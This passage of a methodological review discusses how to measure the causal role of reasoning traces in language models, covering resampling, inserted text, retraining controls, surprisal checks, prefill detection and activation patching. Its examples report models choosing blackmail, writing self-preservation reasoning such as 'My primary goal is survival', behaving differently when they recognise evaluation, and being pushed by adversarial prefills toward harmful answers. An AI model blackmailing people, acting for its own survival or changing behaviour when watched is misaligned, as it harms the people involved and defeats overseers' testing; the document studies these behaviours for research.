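4. Compare their outcomes with the outcomes when the original sentence stays in place.

If $S_i$ is the original sentence, $T_i$ its replacement, $A$ the outcome with $S_i$ in place and $A'$ the outcome after resampling, the importance of the sentence is

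$$D_{\text{KL}}\bigl[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A)\,\bigr].$$

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of outcomes have the same probabilities. Raising the chance of one of two outcomes from 50% to 60% gives a divergence of about 0.02.

The comparison is close to a randomised trial. Only the text carries over from one token to the next, so two continuations of the same opening differ only in the randomly sampled next sentence and what follows from it. No hidden trait of the model can therefore make one continuation both skip the sentence and avoid blackmail. The control, however, is a mixture of whatever else the model might have written at that point, not an absence of reasoning.

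### Hand-written and natural insertions

Resampling can also supply text to insert. Macar and colleagues added sentences that might discourage blackmail or whistleblowing, such as doubts and ethical concerns. They wrote the off-policy sentences by hand or took them from other models' traces or from the same model's traces in other contexts. For the on-policy sentences, they sampled many possible next sentences from the model and chose one with the intended meaning.

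The effects of the off-policy sentences clustered near zero, while the on-policy sentences had larger and more consistent effects and in some cases eliminated the behaviour. Off-policy sentences chosen with the help of the model's own token probabilities still did worse than on-policy ones. Unfamiliar text can therefore hide an effect as well as create one, because a model may ignore a sentence that doesn't fit.

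The resampled sentences may have worked better partly because their objections were more relevant, not only because they were more familiar. One of them, "However, that's speculative", responds to the plan just before it, while a stock phrase such as "But I'm not sure" could appear anywhere. In the blackmail scenario, hand-written and resampled sentences also differed less in their immediate effects than in the final outcomes. The model changed its plan straight after 64.7% of hand-written sentences and 67.4% of resampled ones. On mathematics problems, resampled sentences had no immediate effect in 32.3% of cases, compared with 9.2% for hand-written ones, so on-policy text doesn't always have more influence.

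Text from a nearly identical prompt is a compromise between the two. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a professor's opinion that the answer was (B), and selected 40 traces that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They placed the opening sentences of each trace after the same question without the hint, and let the model continue 100 times. The more sentences they transplanted, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, usually with no sudden jump. Without the hint, the model did not immediately reject the transplanted text, presumably because it could have written something similar itself.

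### Content that comes back

Deleting a sentence doesn't remove its content if the model writes it again later. To measure this, Macar and colleagues define a sentence's resilience as the number of rounds of resampling that its content survives. They resample from the sentence's position and search the new text for the closest match. If the match is similar enough, they resample again from the match's position, and they repeat this until no close match appears or they reach a maximum number of rounds.

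Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", disappeared after about one to four rounds, sooner than any other kind. The researchers then recalculated each sentence's importance using only continuations in which its content never returned. Self-preservation sentences scored between 0.001 and 0.003, while sentences that formed a plan scored higher. In the original calculation, all kinds of sentences had scored about the same.

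Studies of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, show that resampling can fail to remove content from a trace. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, who tested whether writing about being evaluated changes what a model does. They used eight open models and 500 items from each of four benchmarks, on safety, alignment, moral dilemmas and political opinions. They cut traces before the first remark about evaluation and let the models continue. Most models needed several attempts to produce a trace without such a remark, and many traces still had one after the limit of 20 attempts.

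The researchers also inserted remarks about evaluation into traces that had none. For comparison, they inserted sentences of general self-reflection at the same positions, so that both arms contained equally foreign text. Remarks about evaluation made noncommittal answers to political questions 11.3 percentage points more common when inserted at the start of the trace, but had almost no effect when inserted a third of the way through. The researchers suggest that models settle on a direction early and mention evaluation afterwards. Someone who tested only the later position would have missed the effect.

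Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) found the same difficulty with removal in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*. When they cut Qwen3-32B's traces before a remark about evaluation, 66% of continuations contained another such remark. Of these, 53% had it in the first new sentence and 78% within the first four. This left much the same content in both arms, so they abandoned the comparison.

The behaviour may remain even after resampling removes the words. UK AISI used a model trained to believe that evaluators prefer Python code with type hints, which are optional labels for the kind of data a program handles. The model added them in about 70% of test cases when told it was being evaluated, and in 12% when told it was in ordinary use. The researchers took responses that mentioned evaluation and resampled until the mention was gone or they had made 20 attempts. About half of the resulting responses still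 had type hints. When they told the model not to reason, the rate was only about 25%, so some of the reasoning that didn't mention evaluation probably still promoted type hints.

Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, removed every mention they could detect from similar models. The gap in type hints between test and ordinary settings was still 7.0 percentage points in one model and 65.3 in another. A model may therefore still perform the computation behind a sentence when its resampled trace omits that sentence.

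Keeping only the continuations where the content never returns also creates a selection effect. Suppose 80% of continuations end in blackmail when the original sentence is left in place. With the sentence deleted, 66 of 100 continuations bring the content back, and 80% of those end in blackmail, compared with 20% of the other 34. The rate over all 100 is about 60%, so deleting the sentence lowers it by 20 points, but using only those 34 makes the apparent drop 60 points. The content may be missing from those 34 because the model happened to turn to another email, which would have led it away from blackmail anyway.

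The original calculation avoids this problem because it selects only on the replacement sentence. The stricter version also selects on later text, which depends partly on the replacement and partly on chance. In this example, selecting on later text may exaggerate the content's importance, so the high scores for planning sentences deserve more caution than the low scores for self-preservation.

### Why longer traces look worse

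Comparing natural traces of different lengths requires no editing, but it confuses the effect of extra reasoning with the effect of difficulty, because models write more when they find a problem difficult. Suppose a model solves 90% of easy problems and 40% of hard ones, however much it writes. If 80% of its short traces are for easy problems and 80% of its long traces are for hard ones, short traces will be right 80% of the time and long ones 50%. Longer reasoning will appear to lower accuracy by 30 percentage points, even though length has no effect.

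*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) shows how strong this confound can be. Earlier studies had reported that a model's internal state near the start of a trace predicts whether the final answer will be right. Bulut reconstructed one of these results with public data from a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and measured the probability that the predictor scores a randomly chosen correct attempt above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Four tokens into the trace, the predictor reached 0.849 across problems. When only attempts at the same problem were compared, it averaged 0.496 over the 22 problems with enough right and wrong attempts, which means it had mostly detected which problems were hard.

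Comparing attempts at the same problem removes differences between problems, but one attempt can still go worse than another. A model that makes a false start may write a longer trace and also be more likely to fail, so longer traces can fail more often even if the extra text doesn't cause the failures.

### Short and long traces with the same plan

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, tried to control for this too. They sampled each of 25 models many times on the same question, then paired a shorter trace with one that followed the same plan but was at least 1.5 times as long. A language model judged whether the plans matched, with the numbers hidden. Neither trace was off-policy, because the model under study had written both for that question.

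For Qwen3-4B, the raw correlation between length and accuracy was −0.252, which could suggest that long reasoning did harm. With the plan held constant, it was close to zero. These are the differences in accuracy between the longer and shorter traces on MATH-500, with 95% confidence intervals. As a check, Wang and Reid repeated the matching with a second judge, Claude Opus 4.8:

| Models | Difference, first judge (points) | Difference, Claude Opus 4.8 (points) |
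|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | +1.9 (1.0 to 2.7) | +3.2 (2.2 to 4.3) |
| Other reasoning models | −0.5 (−1.0 to 0.0) | −0.7 (−1.2 to −0.1) |
| Models without reasoning training | +0.4 (−1.6 to 2.3) | −2.4 (−4.6 to −0.2) |

The differences were small everywhere, though a few models gained more from length on the easier GSM8K problems, including Mistral-7B with 7.9 points. Where length helped, another model labelled the extra text but was not shown which trace had been correct. Checks and test calculations were more common in longer traces that succeeded where the shorter one failed, but restatement and elaboration were not.

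These results are best read as evidence that models gain little from carrying out the same plan at greater length. They do not establish whether the model needs to reason, because even the shorter trace in each pair is a full solution. Requiring the same plan also excludes one of the main ways extra reasoning could help, since the model might otherwise notice that its first plan is failing and switch to another.

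Wang and Reid's second experiment uses less natural traces in exchange for tighter control. Language models rewrote traces in concise and verbose forms that kept the same operations, and four target models answered from each version with the numbers hidden. Verbose rewrites did better in 25 of 32 model-benchmark combinations according to at least one of two methods for checking that the content matched. By the method that covered all eight benchmarks, the typical gain was 1 to 4 points, but results ranged from a loss of 21 points to a gain of 28.

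A pilot for this experiment tested whether verbose rewrites were on-policy. It used speculative decoding, in which one model proposes tokens and another accepts or rejects each one according to how likely it would have been to write it. The target model rejected the first token of all 335 rewrites, even those it had written itself under a different prompt. This shows that the rewrites began in an unusual way, but it is little evidence about the rest of the text. Some reasoning models begin almost every trace with "Okay", so they might reject any other opening.

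In another experiment, the researchers gave six models concise solutions to GSM8K problems, averaging 19 words, and the same solutions padded to about 119 words with fluent text that contained no reasoning. The padding changed accuracy by between −2.5 and +4.9 points. Fuller solutions of about 139 words beat the padded ones by 2.1 to 24.7 points. Wang and Reid conclude that padding recovers none of the benefit of verbose reasoning. This holds for every model except Mistral-7B, where padding recovered about a sixth of what the fuller solution added.

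### Starting again as a control

Another control the model can produce itself is a fresh attempt, which Bulut used to reinterpret truncation curves. If a model usually succeeds from some point in its trace but not from earlier ones, the reason may be only that the remaining work now fits within the continuation's token limit, rather than that the model made a breakthrough there.

Let $p(t;B)$ be the success rate after keeping the first $t$ tokens of a trace and allowing $B$ more, and let $R(C)$ be the success rate of new attempts with $C$ tokens. The advantage of the old text is

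$$\text{adv}(t) = p(t;B) - R(t+B).$$

Both terms use the same total number of tokens. Bulut applied this test to two small models on 89 mathematics problems each. Only one of the 178 cases clearly showed that the old text held something a fresh start could not replace. In early tests, one model seemed to have breakthroughs midway through its traces. But when Bulut raised the limit on continuations from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens, the model solved the same problems by continuing from the first 16 tokens of those traces.

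The earlier text still saved work. In nine cases where total tokens matched exactly, continuing from it always beat starting again, by a median of 31 points. Some of this advantage was to be expected, because Bulut had selected cases where continuations from the last cut usually succeeded. The restart control measures what a particular piece of reasoning adds over new reasoning, not what reasoning adds over none.

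### The cost, and the missing arm

Resampling takes a lot of computation. For an outcome that occurs half the time, the standard error of the measured rate is $0.5/\sqrt{n}$, which is 5 percentage points with $n = 100$ continuations. The difference between two such rates has a standard error of about 7 points. Reducing that to 1.5 points would take more than 2,200 continuations in each arm for every sentence tested.

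In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) generated 1.77 billion tokens to study two 8-billion-parameter models on 100 questions. With 1,000 continuations for each possible next token, most of the apparent changes between neighbouring tokens disappeared, leaving only a few sharp turns. In a chart based on 20 continuations, sampling noise can therefore look like many important steps. The researchers found that pooling neighbouring positions, except across apparent turns, could cut the computation to an eighth with a small loss of accuracy. Near the largest turns, though, pooling gave slightly worse estimates than the raw data. Since these are often the steps of most interest, it makes sense to find candidates with light sampling and then sample them heavily.

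Some reasoning models almost never close their reasoning block immediately, so drawing more samples doesn't provide a usable control without reasoning. The rare exceptions can also be misleading. In the data that Bulut analysed, a few attempts seem to have answered without reasoning, but most of these were failures on two problems. Any difference between them and ordinary attempts would reflect those problems more than what reasoning contributes.

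### Training until the control is familiar

When a model doesn't produce the control naturally, researchers can train it to. This remedy comes from research on image classifiers. Researchers had tested which pixels matter to a classifier by deleting the supposedly important ones and measuring the drop in accuracy, but a picture full of blank patches is also unlike anything in training. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) therefore used a method they call remove and retrain. They deleted pixels from both the training and the test images, then trained new classifiers from scratch.

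On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, a classifier scored 76.7% on intact images and 0.5% when a random 90% of pixels were replaced by the average colour. Classifiers retrained on such altered images scored 63.5% on them, so most of the 76-point drop was not due to missing information.

But the remaining 13 points don't exactly measure how much the original classifier relied on the missing pixels, because, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge, the retrained classifier is a different model. Neighbouring pixels contain much of the same information, so the new model can learn to rely on those that are left, even if the old one ignored them. If accuracy stays high after retraining, the deleted part was replaceable, but the original model may still have used it.

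The pattern of deletion also affects how well a retrained model performs. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed half of each bird photograph in a dataset. Retrained classifiers scored 71% when the missing pixels were scattered at random and 28% when they formed a single block. Song and colleagues also blurred the maps of supposedly important pixels before using them to choose what to delete. Blurring can't add information about the classifier, but it lowered accuracy after retraining in 76 of 81 comparisons, which made the maps look better. For written reasoning, the equivalent would be to compare deleting every other word with deleting the same number of words in one block. A retrained model might learn to fill the small gaps but not the large one.

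*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) proposes a different approach, Counterfactual Training, which includes incomplete inputs in the original training so that the model under study has already encountered them. This avoids switching models halfway through the study, but it requires control over the training, and the results may not apply to models trained in the usual way.

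Training can make a control for written reasoning familiar to the model, as in AdaptThink's non-thinking mode and models trained to use filler. Language models can adapt to such training in more ways than image classifiers can. They may learn to reason in the visible reply, memorise common answers or do more computation in a single forward pass. The small transformers could not add on the 60-hour clock without their chains. Retraining them might have shown that they could learn the direct method, but not that they had learned it before.

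Retraining is therefore most useful for finding out whether a model can do a task without writing its reasoning, especially if a developer or user might train it further. It is much less useful for finding out whether the original model's answer depended on a particular trace.

A second retrained copy can help explain why retraining improves a model's score without its trace. Suppose the original model scores 80% with its own traces and 30% with an empty one, and training on direct answers raises the second score to 55%. Another copy, trained for equally long on the same problems but still writing traces, scores 36% with an empty one. Practice on the problems then accounts for about 6 of the 25 points gained. The other 19 could come from familiarity with the empty trace or from new ways of solving the problems. Testing the copy trained on direct answers at intervals during training can help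 distinguish these explanations, because a jump after a few examples more likely reflects familiarity, while a slow rise over thousands suggests the model is learning to do without its trace.

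## Checking that a control changed only what it was meant to change

Resampling and retraining are not always practical, and many studies still rely on text that the model didn't write. Four checks can reveal whether such a control did more than remove the reasoning. They don't measure $S$, the effect of the unfamiliar situation, but each can show that $S$ is too large to ignore. The checks below are ordered from least to most demanding.

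### How surprising is the text?

One forward pass is enough to measure how unusual a text is for a model, whoever wrote it. The surprisal of a token $x_t$ is

$$s_t = -\ln p(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

which is 0 for a token the model was certain of, 0.7 for one it gave a 50% chance and 4.6 for one it gave a 1% chance. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the average surprisal.

Suppose a model gives the first four tokens of its own trace probabilities of 0.99, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.6. The surprisals are 0.01, 0.22, 0.69 and 0.51, with an average of 0.36 and a perplexity of 1.4. The first four tokens of an inserted text have probabilities of 0.0001, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.7. Their surprisals are 9.21, 0.69, 0.92 and 0.36, with an average of 2.79 and a perplexity of 16. Nearly all of the difference comes from the inserted text's first token, without which its average would be 0.66. But in a text of 400 tokens whose other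 tokens average 0.40, the same first token would raise the average only to 0.42. The first token's surprisal and rank (1 for the most likely token, 2 for the next) are therefore worth reporting separately from the average. A bad first token is also weak evidence about the rest of the text, as with the 335 rewritten traces whose first token the target model always rejected.

The text has to be scored in the context where it will appear in the experiment. If the instruction to write a paraphrase were still in the prompt, the paraphrase would look far more natural than it will in the reasoning block. *Rollout-Time Intervention* (2026), which describes a way to train agents on corrected attempts, similarly removes everything specific to the correction before rescoring the response, and discards responses with high perplexity.

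A natural baseline for a control's surprisal is that of the model's own traces for the same problems. *InT* (2026) compared several kinds of trace by their likelihood under a base model. The model's own traces with short corrections were the most likely, followed by its self-reflection, outputs from DeepSeek-R1 and, last, reference solutions. A polished solution can therefore be less likely under the model than its own less polished reasoning. A control fails this check if its average surprisal is well outside the range of the model's own traces, or if surprisal jumps where the inserted text begins.

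Passing a surprisal check proves much less than failing one, because surprisal measures how well the model predicts a text, not what the model does after reading it. A count to 100 has a very low average surprisal, since the next number after "41 42 43" is almost certain, yet it lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on arithmetic expressions by 21 points. Similarly, a single wrong digit hardly changes the average surprisal of a long trace but can change the answer.

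Researchers can get closer to that by measuring surprisal just after the change. Cetoli (2026), in *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, had 19 open models answer simple factual questions and replaced every "the" with an unrelated word, such as "scarf", as the model wrote. Over the next eight tokens, which the model chose itself, average surprisal was higher than in an undisturbed answer for all 19 models, by 0.06 to 0.54. (The comparison was with the whole undisturbed answer rather than with the same positions in it, so the exact sizes are rough.)

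The models' comments on the change were a poor guide to its effect. Between 62% and 97% of replies became incoherent, repetitive or fixated on the odd word, but only 1% to 46% included a remark that a word was out of place, and fewer than 0.1% mentioned that a word had been substituted. Surprisal rose most for gpt-oss-20b, but only 13% of its replies included a remark on the odd word, compared with 46% for Qwen2.5-14B, where surprisal rose a third as much.

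### Does the model notice?

Trials sometimes ask patients to guess which treatment they received, and researchers can likewise ask a model whether it wrote the text in its turn. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with harmless preferences, such as indie games or blockbusters. They kept only questions on which a model chose the same option in all seven rewordings, then inserted text in favour of the other option. They used three kinds of insertion:

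- the beginning of a stretch of reasoning, cut off in mid-sentence;
- the first 15 to 30 words of the reply, also cut off;
- a complete earlier reply, after which the user asks for a final choice.

Detection was scored by asking the model afterwards whether any of its earlier text had been inserted, without letting it reason before answering. Resistance was scored by whether the model's final choice differed from the one the inserted text favoured.

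Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9% to 35% of the insertions, depending on the kind, and never flagged its own untouched text. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of insertions detected and the share of untouched texts accepted, was therefore 55% to 68%, compared with 50% for guessing. Open models such as Gemma 3 27B and DeepSeek V3 detected almost none of the insertions.

Detection and resistance often came apart. These are the shares of Opus 4.5's responses that showed one without the other:

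| Insertion | Detected but followed | Resisted but not detected |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 11% | 25% |
| Start of the reply | 28% | 12% |
| Earlier reply | 4% | 28% |

Across all models and conditions, the correlation between the two was 0.08. When Opus 4.5 resisted the inserted text, it often wrote "actually" or "on reflection" first, but in 40% of cases it gave its usual answer without acknowledging the text.

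If a researcher plants an error in the reasoning trace and the model silently returns to its usual answer, the answer appears not to depend on the trace, although the model might follow the same step closely when nobody has changed it. This can seriously distort the result of an ablation. A model that detects the error and follows it anyway may distort the result much less. A study that only checks whether the model noticed the error would miss the first problem and might overstate the second.

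Detection and resistance depend on different cues. When another model reworded the insertion without changing its argument, the odds of detection rose by a factor of 4.7 for Opus 4.5 and 22.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5, but did not change for Gemini 3 Flash. Rewording had no consistent effect on resistance. Resistance depended on whether the text argued against the model's preference, which multiplied the odds by 6.5 to 32.4 across eight models. Part of this effect is built into the measure, because a model can resist text it already agrees with only by abandoning its own preference. Still, the pattern suggests that resistance often reflects a stable preference rather than recognition of tampering. On moral questions and questions about the model's own goals, Opus 4.5 resisted 87% of inserted reasoning, up from 49%, while its balanced accuracy fell from 67% to 53%.

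Making the insertion sound like the model is only a partial remedy. When the writer of the insertions had five of Opus 4.5's responses to imitate, detection of the three kinds of insertion fell from 34%, 35% and 9% to 6%, 0% and 0%, but resistance fell by less.

### How to ask

How well a model detects changes to its reasoning depends heavily on how it is asked. With opposing text in its reasoning, Opus 4.5 reached a balanced accuracy of 72% when it had to answer at once and 96% when it could reason first, so a low score from a quick question is a lower bound on what the model can detect. Warning the model about insertions before it responded raised resistance by 17 to 45 points. Because the warning changes the behaviour that the ablation is meant to measure, it is safer to ask about insertions only after recording the answer. When Wang and colleagues asked models to continue altered conversations,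 only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever remarked on the alteration unprompted.

Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, tested two questions on models that a prefill had pushed towards answering harmful requests. Qwen3-14B almost always answered no when asked whether anyone had tampered with its response, whether or not there was a prefill. When asked whether it had meant to give the response, it answered yes for 84% of its natural responses and 42% of the prefilled ones. The drop was apparently a reaction to harmful content rather than to the insertion, because the figure was again 84% with a placebo, a harmless prefill of the same length taken from an answer on an unrelated topic. Gemma-3-27B answered yes to the second question for 49% of its natural responses, 35% of those with a harmful prefill and only 14% of those with the placebo. It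 may have recognised the insertion, or merely seen that the text had nothing to do with the request.

A model's answer about whether it wrote a text can also depend on whether the text succeeded at its task. In Wang and colleagues' programming tests, GPT-5.2 and some Gemini models were more likely to claim an attempt as their own if it had succeeded, much as patients in a trial who feel better may conclude that they are on the drug. Opus 4.6 denied writing almost every attempt, including most of its own successful ones, so it would have seemed excellent at detecting text it hadn't written if the tests had not included untouched texts for comparison.

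### Edits to reasoning traces

Closed models don't allow prefills in their real reasoning block, so Wang and colleagues put the inserted reasoning in the reply, under a visible thinking tag. When Opus 4.5 detected the insertion and gave a reason, it cited the unusual structure, mostly the tag, in 97% of cases. Its detection rate may therefore reflect the tag more than the inserted reasoning.

Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, tested real reasoning blocks in four open models (gpt-oss-120b, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B) on problems from GPQA-Diamond, MMLU-Pro and AIME 2025. They used six edits: inserting an irrelevant step, deleting one step, deleting the second half, paraphrasing one step, paraphrasing everything, and substituting another model's trace for the same problem. In the detection tests, they used four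 of these edits and left half of the traces unedited.

Even when warned that a trace might have been changed, most models were only slightly better than chance (50%) at telling whether it had been, and the difference was often not significant. On GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, this was true even when the second half of the trace had been removed. Without the warning, accuracy was at chance. Models detected edits to their own traces no better than edits to other models' traces, so what ability they had was probably a general ability to spot odd reasoning.

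In another test, the researchers told the models what kind of edit they had made and asked where it was. On MMLU-Pro, the models located an irrelevant inserted step in 42.5% to 89.5% of cases, but they located a deleted or paraphrased step in only a few per cent.

Given these results, an explicit suspicion of tampering is unlikely to explain a drop in accuracy when a control deletes or rewords reasoning in open models of this generation. The results are less reassuring about borrowed traces, which are easy to recognize as irrelevant.

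### An edit that should do nothing

The third check is to reinsert the model's own trace unchanged, using the same software and the same method of eliciting the answer as for the control. Accuracy should equal that of ordinary use, and any drop comes from the procedure. If a model scores 80% in ordinary use, 76% with its own trace reinserted and 30% with the control, the fair comparison is between 76% and 30%. Because the model can copy the answer from a complete trace, the check is worth repeating with traces cut just before the answer line, which the model then resumes.

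When a control changes more than it was meant to, the cause is often mundane. Converting a trace to text and back can split it into different tokens, especially where the trace was cut. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, the software added hidden formatting tags to GPT-5.2's messages when it reloaded them. Opus 4.5 mentioned the tags as a sign that the text was not its own, and its answers changed substantially once the researchers removed them. Questions that ask a model whether a text is its own should also be tested on unaltered text. Most models accepted their own unaltered text nearly every time, but Gemini 3 Flash rejected 7.9% of its own reasoning.

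A second version of the check makes a change that should be too small to matter. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) cut correct traces from nine reasoning models at five points, made one of seven edits, and had the model complete each edited trace eight times. The mildest edit added one correct step written by another model. After one such step, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 wrote "Wait, actually, that's correct" and continued. In unedited traces, 15.3% of sentences expressed doubt. This share rose after the added step, though less than after noise or false statements, and returned to normal within about five sentences.

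Accuracy mostly held, but one model's traces became much longer. After the correct step, Phi-4-reasoning-plus wrote 404% more than in its original traces, while the other eight models wrote between 0.3% less and 14% more. Phi-4-reasoning-plus also wrote 390% more after an incorrect step and 392% more after a false fact. Because the increase was nearly the same for all three edits, it probably came from cutting and resuming the trace.

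A control arm that continued from the unedited trace would have settled this, but all seven edits change the trace. Such an arm would also have corrected for using only problems that every model had solved. A model that solved a problem once will sometimes fail when it continues from the middle of the same trace, so some of the failures after each edit would have happened without the edit.

Paraphrasing changed more than the wording. The rewritten traces kept their content, according to a manual check of 100, but only 6.8% of their sentences expressed doubt. The models continued in the same confident style, with doubt in 7.6% of the sentences they added. When the researchers paraphrased only the first tenth of a trace, most of the models then wrote about 60% less. Of all the edits, paraphrasing lowered accuracy most consistently. It may have done so by removing the habit of double-checking,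 which is a simpler explanation than the one a reader might infer from accuracy alone, that the original wording carried hidden information.

### Replacing hidden states

The last check changes the model's internal computation while keeping the text the same. At each position and layer, a transformer holds a list of numbers, called a hidden state, that later layers and positions can use. In a method called patching, researchers can run a problem with and without written reasoning, copy hidden states from the run without reasoning into the reasoning positions of the other run, and see whether the answer becomes less likely. If patching agrees with a text ablation, the result is more credible, because the two methods put the model in different kinds of unusual conditions.

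Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter*, tried this with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model. Let $\Delta_{\text{CoT}}$ be the fall in the log-probability of a fixed answer after patching the reasoning, and $\Delta_{\text{control}}$ the fall after patching an equal number of random positions elsewhere, with any rise counted as zero. Their measure of the reasoning's influence is

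$$\text{CMI} = \frac{\max(0,\ \Delta_{\text{CoT}} - \Delta_{\text{control}})}{\Delta_{\text{CoT}} + \Delta_{\text{control}}}.$$

If patching the reasoning lowers the log-probability by 0.9 and patching random positions lowers it by 0.3, the CMI is 0.5. A CMI of zero means the reasoning positions mattered no more than random ones.

Four of the eight test items scored zero, including both questions about the capital of France. The highest score was 0.56, for a logic question with a wrong answer, and the average was about 0.14. The researchers conclude that models often produce answers independently of their reasoning.

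The evidence is too weak to support that. The researchers wrote the eight traces themselves, and several of the questions need little reasoning. The baseline probabilities are more worrying. One trace includes the calculation 40 × 3 = 120, yet the model gave the answer "120" a log-probability of −21, which is a probability of less than one in a billion. The prompts printed in the paper already end with the final answer, so the test may have measured how likely the model was to repeat that answer.

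Even a sound version of the test gives different results depending on which layers are patched. The first arithmetic item had an average CMI of only 0.08, but patching certain layers gave the maximum of 1. On a set of yes-or-no questions, the effect appeared in layers 18 to 24 of Qwen2.5-0.5B and in the first few layers of DialoGPT-large, an older model. Patching only the early layers would therefore have made the reasoning look irrelevant in Qwen and influential in DialoGPT. Patching also introduces its own distribution shift, because it mixes hidden states from two runs, which never happens in training. Patching the random positions helps to control for this. It caused large drops in two of the items that scored zero, so those scores may reflect the model's sensitivity to any patching rather than a lack of influence from the reasoning.

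Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger’s CoT*, used internal changes to find out what a text edit had done. They gave gpt-oss-20b 256 additions of three-digit numbers with traces in a fixed format. In one step, they changed a number that the model was about to use, for example from "511 + 30" to "611 + 30", and checked whether it wrote 641 or 541. The model followed the edited number in only 21.1% of cases.

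They then fixed the model's attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on each earlier one. The model followed the edited number 73.3% of the time when the patterns were copied from unedited problems, but only 14.7% when they were copied from other edited problems, so copying alone doesn't explain the rise. The edit seems to have made the model draw less on the number it would normally have used, perhaps because the correct number came just before it. When the researchers instead patched the edited number into a single layer, the model mostly followed it if they patched layers 5 to 19, and gave the original answer if they patched earlier or later.

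A researcher who relied on the text edit alone would conclude that the model uses this step about a fifth of the time. Freezing the attention patterns suggests nearly three quarters, but it also puts the model in an unnatural state, because the model can no longer respond to a contradiction in its own trace. Kang and colleagues found the same pattern in only a few other steps, where it was mostly weaker. For the step they studied most closely, however, the edit itself probably caused much of the model's apparent independence from the trace.

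## Choosing the arms and analysing the result: a worked example

Checks like these can rule out a control, but choosing one also requires knowing the target quantity. The table suggests a control arm to start with for each of the five quantities. Its last column lists a second arm that can reveal the most likely bias in the first.

| Target quantity | Control | Holds fixed | Removes | Likely bias | Second arm that exposes it |
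|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from reasoning in use | Direct answer in a mode that the model supports | Model, question, familiar situation | Whole trace, with its cues and answer line | Too small if the model reasons in its reply | Same mode with a hard token limit |
| Whether the model can do the task without reasoning | Best of several direct-answer methods | Question, ban on written working | Whole trace | Ability looks too low, because no search covers every method | Brief training on direct answers |
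| Effect of content | Filler tokens | Length and position | Everything about the problem | Too large if filler disrupts the model, too small if it helps | Own trace with the same filler added |
| Effect of exact wording | Paraphrase | Facts, order, conclusion | Phrasing | Too small, because the model can copy the answer line | Original and paraphrase, both without answer lines |
| Dependence of one answer on one step | New continuations, with and without the step | Question and earlier steps | The step and what followed it | Too small if the content comes back | Only continuations where it never comes back |

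*ROM* (2026) shows how extra arms can separate two explanations for a result. It describes a method that detects overthinking in a trace, cuts the trace at that point and adds a cue for the final answer. Better accuracy could come from cutting in the right places or from the cue, which gets an answer out of traces that would otherwise run out of tokens. One control therefore keeps the full trace and adds only the cue, and this had a small effect. Two others keep the same overall share of the reasoning as the method but choose where to cut without looking at the content. The method beat cuts at a fixed fraction of each trace by 6.7 to 16.0 percentage points and random cuts by 9.5 to 21.3, so where the trace is cut does seem to matter.

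### Seven arms and six answers

In this invented experiment, a researcher runs a reasoning model on the same 1,000 mathematics problems in each of seven arms. The problems have numerical answers so that guessing rarely works.

| Arm | Accuracy | Own trace minus this arm | What the difference estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own trace | 84% | – | – |
| Trained non-thinking mode | 52% | 32 points | Gain from reasoning in use |
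| Forced empty trace | 46% | 38 points | Loss of the trace, plus any harm from closing the block at once |
| Filler tokens | 55% | 29 points | Value of the content beyond what filler provides |
| Borrowed trace | 43% | 41 points | Value of the content, plus any harm from misleading text |
| Own trace without its answer line | 78% | 6 points | Value of stating the answer when the steps are already there |
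| Paraphrase | 81% | 3 points | Effect of exact wording, plus any mistakes by the paraphraser |

Depending on which arms are compared, the "contribution of reasoning" ranges from 3 to 41 points, and all of these figures are arithmetically correct. Someone deciding whether to pay for reasoning tokens needs the 32-point difference. A developer who claims that the model can't solve such problems without written reasoning needs the 55% accuracy, which already makes the claim untenable for more than half of the problems. The 3- and 6-point differences are almost no evidence of whether the model needs to reason, because it still has a nearly complete solution in its context in both of those arms.

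The 6-point figure also depends on what counts as the answer line. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* includes a stricter control that strips every occurrence of the correct answer from the trace. This prevents the model from copying earlier statements of the answer, but if the answer is 12, it may also delete a 12 that the calculation needs.

Prompts may differ between the arms, depending on what the study is estimating. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the ten-government International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends scoring all outputs identically but allows prompts to vary when the goal is to find a model's best performance. A researcher estimating the best no-CoT accuracy should therefore tailor the prompt to the model, while one estimating the effect of content should change as little else as possible.

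### The gap between two arms without reasoning

The non-thinking mode and the forced empty trace both remove the whole trace, but their accuracies differ by 6 points. If they remove exactly the same thing, this gap is the difference between their $S$ terms, and the empty trace is the more disruptive of the two. This is the most likely explanation, because the model was trained in non-thinking mode, and its training probably never included a thinking block that it hadn't closed itself.

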